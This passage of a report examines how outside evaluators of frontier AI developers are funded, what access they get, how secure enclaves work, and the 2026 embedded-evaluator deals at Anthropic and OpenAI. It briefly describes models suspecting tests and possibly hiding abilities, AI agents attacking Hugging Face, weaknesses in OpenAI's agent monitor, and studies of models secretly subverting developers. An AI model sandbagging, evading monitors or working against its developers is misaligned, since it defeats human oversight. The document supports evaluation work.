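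If one fund paid for everything, evaluators would depend on it as they now depend on developers. An evaluator that fell out with the administrator would have no other funder, and a developer that captured the administrator would control all evaluators' funding. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but said a handful of entities should not control oversight, according to The Straits Times. The fund could divide its budget among several panels that choose separately, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its recommenders. Evaluators could also keep other sources of income.

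The fund might also come to depend on its evaluators. Scholl argues that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and notes that the accountants of the failed exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. If only two organisations could test a model for biological risks, the fund could hardly dismiss one for careless work. The fund should therefore spend some of its early money on training new evaluators.

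### Payment by insurers

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has reason to want accurate evaluations. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace today's German safety inspectors, known as TÜV, back to that association. An AI insurer could similarly pay for evaluations, or offer lower premiums to developers that give access to an evaluator it trusts.

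Miles Brundage expects insurers to create much of the demand for AI audits. He once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, insurers might require an audit before covering OpenAI or Google, or a company that would lose business if its AI system failed. One insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that the company sees audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes.

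An insurer has much less incentive to pay for evaluations that address the worst disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and the developer has $500 million of insurance. The insurer's expected loss is $5 million, while society's is $1 billion. An evaluation that halved the chance of disaster would save the insurer $2.5 million and society $500 million. The insurer would therefore refuse to pay $10 million for the evaluation, even though it would be worth 50 times that much to society.

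Insurers may not cover such disasters. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of a catastrophic AI incident that could not be insured, according to the International Business Times. Insurers could cover boilers because explosions were frequent enough for them to learn the risk and limited enough for them to survive a claim. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are more widespread than boiler risks, and argue that insurance will work only if liability laws make developers pay for the harm they cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments quickly decide what insurers may exclude, and that governments buy AI only from developers with explicit cover for AI risks.

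Insurers also have ties to evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two co-authors who work for the AI Underwriting Company. One of them, Rajiv Dattani, is also a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, according to Bak-Coleman. These links may reflect a shortage of people with the right skills, but an insurer that hired METR would need to disclose them. It would also have to agree to publish the findings, because it could price a policy without making the report public.

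Insurers seem best suited to paying for evaluations of frequent, limited harms, such as a faulty AI system that stops a company from trading. A common fund would have more reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic.

### Payment by philanthropy

Charitable donors can act faster than a fund or an insurer because they don't have to wait for competing developers to agree or for an AI insurance market to form. When METR began talks with Anthropic about embedded evaluation, it planned to use its own money. Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropy unpredictable and too small for the work. METR's fundraising in 2026 makes the criticism about size less convincing for the best-known evaluators, but philanthropy is still unpredictable because a donor may change its priorities or lose its fortune.

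Donors' investments can also raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025, and Forbes later put its size at up to 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would have been worth more than $7 billion. A writer on Substack alleged that this wealth helps to support METR through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but Protos had not verified the claim. Moskovitz replied that he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive denied that the shares had gone to his organisation.

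If the allegation were correct, it would mean that an evaluator that takes no company money could still have a supporter whose grant budget grows when Anthropic does well. It would not show that METR had softened a finding. A common fund financed by several developers would have the same problem more openly, since all of its main contributors would profit from AI. But the fund's administrator could choose which evaluators to support, whereas a foundation usually chooses its own grantees. A donor with shares in a developer could separate itself from evaluators in a similar way by giving to the fund without naming a recipient.

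## What access does an evaluator need, and how can it be given safely?

An evaluator paid generously from a common fund could still be unable to answer the most important questions, because the developer decides what the evaluator may see. Deeper access lets an evaluator answer harder questions, but it also gives more people the chance to leak or steal the developer's secrets.

### What each level of access can show

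Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. The evaluator can use the public interface, as a customer would, to find out whether the product on sale will help. This requires an account and many attempts. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

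If a model refuses a request, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is unable to help or has only learned to decline. Testing a version without safeguards would show which is true. The developer can switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It can also supply a "helpful-only" model, one it has not trained to refuse. The evaluator then learns what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

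An evaluator with permission to fine-tune the model could train it on records of successful break-ins, then repeat the test. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. It shows whether a skilled attacker could make the model more dangerous, which matters most if the developer sells fine-tuning to customers or if someone steals the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

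Reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while it works on a problem, can help evaluators judge whether it did its best. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Apollo Research led the model to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its scores gave little sign that it was hiding its abilities. But OpenAI reported that in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test. Readers could not have learned this from the scores alone.

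A model's written reasoning may leave out things that affect its answer. Its activations, the numbers it calculates internally, can reveal more. An evaluator could train a detector on the activations that appear when a model recognises that it is being tested, then use it on runs where the written reasoning never mentions a test. The evaluator could also alter the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

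An evaluator with a copy of the weights can run the model on its own computers and check whether a result holds when the developer can neither see the test nor change the model between runs. Few outsiders get this access. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that it tends to go to evaluators with deep relationships with a developer, such as those it employs, and that they knew of no developer that had handed over an unprotected copy of an advanced model just to keep a test secret.

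Evaluators can use training records to check a model's history, such as whether its training data contained the test questions. Records of computing use may also point to a second model that the developer never disclosed. Outsiders can sometimes check records without seeing them. The research group EleutherAI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, together showed that outsiders could query a model's non-public training data in this way.

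Only internal documents and staff can show whether a developer follows its own safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may examine a well-behaved flagship product and miss a riskier version that the company uses internally. Release records and interviews with the decision-makers could show whether managers waited for the hacking tests to finish before releasing the model.

An evaluator can skip some of these levels. To check a release decision, for example, it would need the records and interviews but not the weights.

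### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit can support. At each higher level, the auditor has more access and time and relies less on the company's claims.

| Level | Access | Duration | Main evidence | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
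|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Interface to several versions, with reasoning traces and removable filters; some internal information | Weeks to a few months | The auditor's tests and the company's statements | Available, with early pilots complete | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; computing records; safety documents; staff | Months at least | Direct checks, including repeats of some company tests | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
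| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Several years | Continuous monitoring and detailed accounts of computing use | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus short-notice inspections of sites | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

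Brundage and his co-authors placed the best practice of the time at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the dates they gave for both assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

In the hospital case, an AAL-1 auditor might report that the model gave no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack during three weeks of testing. If the company had withheld an important document, the auditor would probably not notice. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the tested model matched the one customers use. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but they could miss a secret training run.

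To reach AAL-3, an auditor would have to track the company's computing power closely enough to rule out any large undisclosed training run, which is technically difficult. AAL-4 assumes the company may be trying hard to deceive its auditors. Its proposed methods include destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and its standard of proof comes from arms control.

AAL-3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. Even an auditor with complete access would not meet AAL-3 if the developer paid, which is another argument for a common fund.

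However, an audit can be strong in some respects and weak in others, which may not be clear from a single number. The six METR researchers at Anthropic have nearly the same access as employees, which goes well beyond AAL-1. But an evaluator with that much access for only three weeks would not meet AAL-2's requirement of months. Reports would be clearer if they stated the access, the time and the evidence separately, along with the level.

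### Ways to deliver access

A developer can give an evaluator an API account with a high usage limit and some safeguards switched off. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the evaluator can't copy them. But the developer receives every test question, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer's promise not to store or reuse them.

Supervised rooms and developer-issued laptops are better suited to documents and code. Companies planning a merger use a similar method. A separate "clean team" reads the other firm's confidential records and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Supervision makes it harder to copy files, but it also lets the developer see which files the evaluator opens. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for testing environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests, which a developer-issued laptop would not normally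 provide.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. Two parties can run a test using the enclave.

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on the software that the enclave will run.
2. The chip calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software, and signs it with the private key.
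3. Both parties check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compare the hash with the one they expect.
4. The evaluator sends in its encrypted questions, and the developer sends in its encrypted weights.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The temporary key that protected its memory disappears.

The parties may also want to hide some of the software, because a developer's code can contain trade secrets. They can allow hidden sections that use only a fixed list of approved basic operations, as long as none of these operations can send data out of the enclave.

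A privacy filter lets outsiders study how people use a model without reading anyone's conversations. Software summarises the conversations and releases only information about large groups.

### One secret test and one secret model

Suppose an evaluator has written 500 secret requests for help with cyberattacks, and a developer's model complies with 100 of them, or 20%. The developer stores the requests, and they end up in the training data for its next model. That model learns to refuse those 500 requests, so it complies with none of them when the evaluator repeats its test, but it still complies with 20% of new requests.

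This could happen by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator therefore wants to keep its questions secret from the developer, and the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret from everyone else. The table shows whom each side must trust.

| Means of delivery | Who could see the questions | Who could see the weights | The evaluator must trust | The developer must trust |
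|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special interface account | Both | Developer | The developer not to store or train on the questions | The evaluator not to share the account or leak dangerous answers |
| Developer's laptop or supervised room | Both | Developer, unless it shows them to the evaluator | The developer not to copy the questions | The evaluator's staff not to repeat what they see |
| Copy of the weights sent to the evaluator | Evaluator | Both | Nobody else with its questions | The evaluator's staff and computer security |
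| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Developer | The chip maker and cloud company not to collude, and the shared software to work | The same companies and software |

A privacy filter does not appear in the table because it protects users' conversations, whereas this test uses none.

In every case, the evaluator also relies on the developer to supply the right model. Because an enclave hides the weights, it could contain a specially prepared, safer model instead of the real one. The evaluator could compare statistical patterns in the model's answers with those of the public product, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests for AAL-2, but an unreleased model has no public version to compare.

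### Two enclave pilots

OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. In place of their real secrets, the partners used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows from a biology dataset. With everyone on the same call, they took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Computation took only 71 seconds of that, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

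A pilot with real secrets followed in 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, tested it with questions that the AI testing organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own secret requests for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

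Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in their announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. The technical paper qualifies this claim. The partners could not inspect all of Google's code or check it against the approved list, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that Google's own services signed and verified the evidence about which software was running.

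An enclave protects its user only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against the user. In the Gemini test, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, so the evaluators still had to trust the company they were testing. Even so, Google would have found it much harder to read their questions than if they had used an ordinary account. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, which neither partner controlled. Repeating the Gemini test on another company's cloud would give evaluators a stronger guarantee, but Google would have to agree to send its weights there.

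OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the early funders of the software that coordinated the test. This funding should worry evaluators less than Google's control of the cloud, because they can inspect OpenMined's code themselves.

The 2026 pilot used a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many. OpenMined warned in an earlier report that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about a model. In both pilots, the human steps, mainly legal agreements and code reviews, took longer than the computation. An enclave works best for a fixed set of questions, because every change to the code needs new approval. Revising a test 20 times, at 28 minutes each, would take everyone involved more than nine hours.

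The US government's standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. A standard setup that lawyers and engineers had already reviewed could save much of this time.

### Studying Claude's users without reading their conversations

Anthropic's 2026 pilot used a privacy filter. METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*.

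The researchers wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?", and Claude answered them for every conversation. A tool called Anthropic Insights grouped similar answers and discarded groups with too few people. The researchers saw only descriptions of the remaining groups and their sizes. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic had presented the tool two years earlier, in *Clio* (2024), as a way to study millions of conversations without reading them.

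The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Outside evaluators could not have learned this by testing the model, no matter how much access they had to it.

Anthropic could review the studies only for privacy, confidential information, material that might help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic chose researchers it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on which data to share. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that it altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups it reviewed in each study, giving a reason each time. Anthropic withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Publishing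 them could help other people do the same, but they might be the data that an evaluator testing those safeguards most wants.

Anthropic also excluded conversations on its Team and Enterprise plans, and those of customers who build products on Claude, from the sample. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how companies use Claude.

Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. They were testing privacy, but accuracy may be the bigger weakness. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. Nobody could read the conversations to catch such mistakes.

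The researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results with Claude's users. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups.

The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the appendix in August. Anthropic described the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, and had not decided whether it could run many more such studies.

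### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reason to fear theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. If every organisation that holds a copy has an independent 1% chance of losing it in a year, giving copies to ten evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 1% to about 10%. That added risk is a strong reason not to send out weights, but a weak reason for withholding reasoning traces or release records from an evaluator.

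The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It wants assessors to prove they can handle secrets before they receive any. It also points out that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and may be impossible without revealing proprietary methods. Anthropic's experience with its pilot supports the claim about time.

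OpenAI has argued less for limits on access. It has given METR and Apollo reasoning traces since GPT-5, and it wants evaluation reports to describe the tested system, the methods and the budget in detail. But it made that detail "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and did not say who would judge whether a concern was valid.

Evaluators can ease the fear of leaks by showing that they keep secrets well. METR limits information about an unreleased model to the researchers working on it. Only those researchers can see the model's answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's software. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Its rules also cover calendar entries that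 might appear on a screen outside a meeting room. METR restricts which devices can reach its systems and has outside experts review its security.

These measures meet much of the Forum's demand for proof, but they are expensive for a small organisation. A university team of three researchers might struggle to match them, so strict security requirements could leave developers with few evaluators to choose from.

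The rules also restrict METR's staff to public information when they comment publicly on developers. Outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer's model is anywhere near completing a given task. A researcher with deep access may therefore have to stay silent in a debate where much less informed people can speak freely.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes dividing sensitive work among several auditors, so that no single person sees everything, and having an independent mediator quickly settle disputes over access. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. This may be hard for an evaluator that wants the company to invite it back.

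## What terms did Anthropic and OpenAI give embedded evaluators in 2026?

Before Anthropic or OpenAI promised embedded evaluation, METR had spent a year working out how an outsider could review secret material and still tell the public something useful. It did this by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

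In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR the full draft of a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work, and the edited text it planned to publish. It asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the cuts affected METR's disagreements with the report.

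METR, which had seen everything that was cut, found the cuts small and justified. They covered matters such as how Anthropic filters training data, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described some of the withheld evidence in general terms.

The review also corrected an error. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic also let METR check the answers in private interviews with staff who volunteered, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published.

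Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, and it made no changes. METR (2026) explained that it used the same four criteria to judge redactions when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. For its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw five passages withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

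OpenAI gave METR weaker rights. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They found several weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected safeguards in use. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed (Reuters, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*), so readers could not tell whether anything was missing.

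### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House accord

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

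OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said the editing had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is better evidence of pressure on evaluators than Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's second-hand account, because the evaluators were describing their own report.

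On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Evaluators issued their own minimum conditions that month in the open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to developers, be protected from retaliation and have no other significant commercial business with the company they examine.

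Anthropic also named its first embedded evaluator in September, Accenture's Faculty, which it agreed to pay directly. The companies had not yet settled what Faculty's staff could see or how they would report their findings.

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could probably satisfy this clause by hiring a firm for a week and keeping the firm's report private.

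### The negotiations over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported editorial independence for evaluators, but as late as 5 October both were seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. Such a ban would be costly for an organisation as small as METR, which would need a separate team for each company.

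Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

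These replies would still allow the companies a good deal of control. Neither company denied wanting to remove confidential information, and by defining "confidential" broadly, a company could remove much of what a veto would let it block. Some facts about how a company trains its models are both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging the risk. By 8 October, however, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one of the people familiar with the talks.

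### Anthropic's three tiers

A week later, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. It said it wanted embedded evaluators because it could not publish all the information relevant to its safety work, some of which would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. The evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and their conclusions about the risks.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, Reuters reported:

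- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and evaluators can challenge these in public.
- Those in the highest tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News. The researchers have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR also gained some editorial freedom. When it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 shortly before,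 Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

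SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, did a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now examining the August report's coverage of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may give it more access and freedom to publish afterward, Reuters reported. A trial period is reasonable for an evaluator that has never handled a developer's secrets. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic during the review, because Anthropic alone decides whether to promote it. Publishing the criteria for moving up a tier would reduce that pressure.

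### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published two reports on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw nothing that would prevent further acceleration.

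Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. He pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had been steady, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear once the results included Anthropic's unreleased models. Deeper access seems to have changed the conclusion, and outsiders could not have reached the new one by testing public products.

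METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August risk report, which an evaluator that feared losing its access might not have done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

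METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important items it could and could not discuss. It could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the secrets they protected.

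METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss more serious, because other experts might have read the evidence differently but cannot check METR's reading. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argued that the science of losing control of AI was too young for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" companies' claims, because there were no settled methods for measuring the danger. If she is right, a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for evidence that many researchers can dispute.

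Anthropic's contractual right to have information removed from the report was also broader than its October announcement suggested. Anthropic had announced that it could require only narrowly defined redactions, but METR's November report states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's staff had worked on the investigation for several months, so they may have agreed to the broader terms before the October announcement. METR's next report should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

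### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise in the White House accord. OpenAI said the evaluators could publish their findings after it had redacted confidential information. It gave each evaluator a different task and different access.

A six-person team from Apollo is working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. In the first stage, Apollo can examine selected models, versions saved partway through training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. It will publish two reports that include the questions it could not answer. According to the announcement quoted by Zvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply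 because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, whose report the station carried, that evaluators can ask to speak to people the company has not already approved.

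Apollo cannot publish what it hears in these conversations on the speaker's word alone. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system failed for two days while staff were using a new model. Apollo can search the monitoring records for the gap and, if it finds one, report it as an independent finding. It can also ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it must leave the failure itself out of the report.

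This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, since the engineer may have misunderstood what happened. But it gives OpenAI the most control over unrecorded information, and obtaining that information is one of the main reasons to interview staff. If only three people knew about the failure, a request for an attestation might also reveal who had talked. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it sought and how many OpenAI declined.

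METR's agreement with OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a period of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed and can set its own priorities within that run. A broader review of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organisations agreeing on what the review would cover.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about internal-only models. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work, with broader access, in early 2027.

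Goodfire analyses the calculations inside models, and its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. They will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi described this as closer to contract work than outside evaluation. That seems fair, since Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI improve its models, although the work may still make them safer.

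The table compares the seven agreements. Dashes mark terms that remain unclear.

| Agreement | Payer | Team size | Duration | Scope | Access to staff and systems | Right to publish | Redaction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic | — | — | Safeguards, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Not settled in September | More limited than METR's | — |
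| Anthropic and METR | METR, from donations | 6 | — | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's, with a few exclusions; staff encouraged to talk | No approval needed | Narrow categories as announced; any non-public information in the November report |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | — | — | — | One chapter of a risk report | Limited (lowest tier) | Approval needed | Anthropic can withhold approval |
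| OpenAI and Apollo | — | 6 | 4 months | Whether models could secretly subvert OpenAI's aims | Selected models and records; approved staff | Two reports; attestation rule | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | METR, from donations | — | — | Bad behaviour in one training run | Saved models, behaviour and monitoring records from that run | After redaction | Confidential information |
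| OpenAI and Transluce | — | — | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and documents; approved staff | After redaction; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | — | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Internal workings of models | Some findings, as work proceeds | Confidential information |

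### How the agreements compare with what evaluators asked for

METR published its proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. In a separate proposal for assessing unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code.

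METR's own terms at Anthropic come closest to these proposals and to the September letter. Its researchers can question staff, use internal systems and publish without approval, and their first reports appeared three weeks after the announcement. In them, METR openly described the scope and limits of the work, as it had promised in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The letter demands that evaluators control their findings, but that control is weaker if they control only the conclusions and the developer can remove most of the best evidence.

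SecureBio's terms clearly fail the letter's test of editorial control, because Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes. Transluce's terms also fall short, because the public knows least about the models that only OpenAI's staff use.

OpenAI's agreement lets METR choose what to investigate, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, which was a broad survey of models that fail to follow their developers' intentions. METR might never see a more dangerous problem that arose in another run.

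Transluce and Apollo have more time than SecureBio, whose test of Astra lasted four days. Transluce has six weeks, or about 30 business days, and Apollo has four months. Both periods are longer than the 20 days that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary, but they may still be too short if the evaluators spend much of that time waiting for documents and permission.

OpenAI was more willing to let evaluators disclose the limits on their work than to remove those limits. In OpenAI's summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently reveal redactions. By November, Apollo could explain how redactions and declined attestations weakened its conclusions, but OpenAI still decided what to redact and what to attest.

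### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Tom's Guide reported that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. The partnership appears to conflict with the letter's condition on other commercial business. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Faculty's parent company, Accenture, would have a harder time selling services based on Claude.

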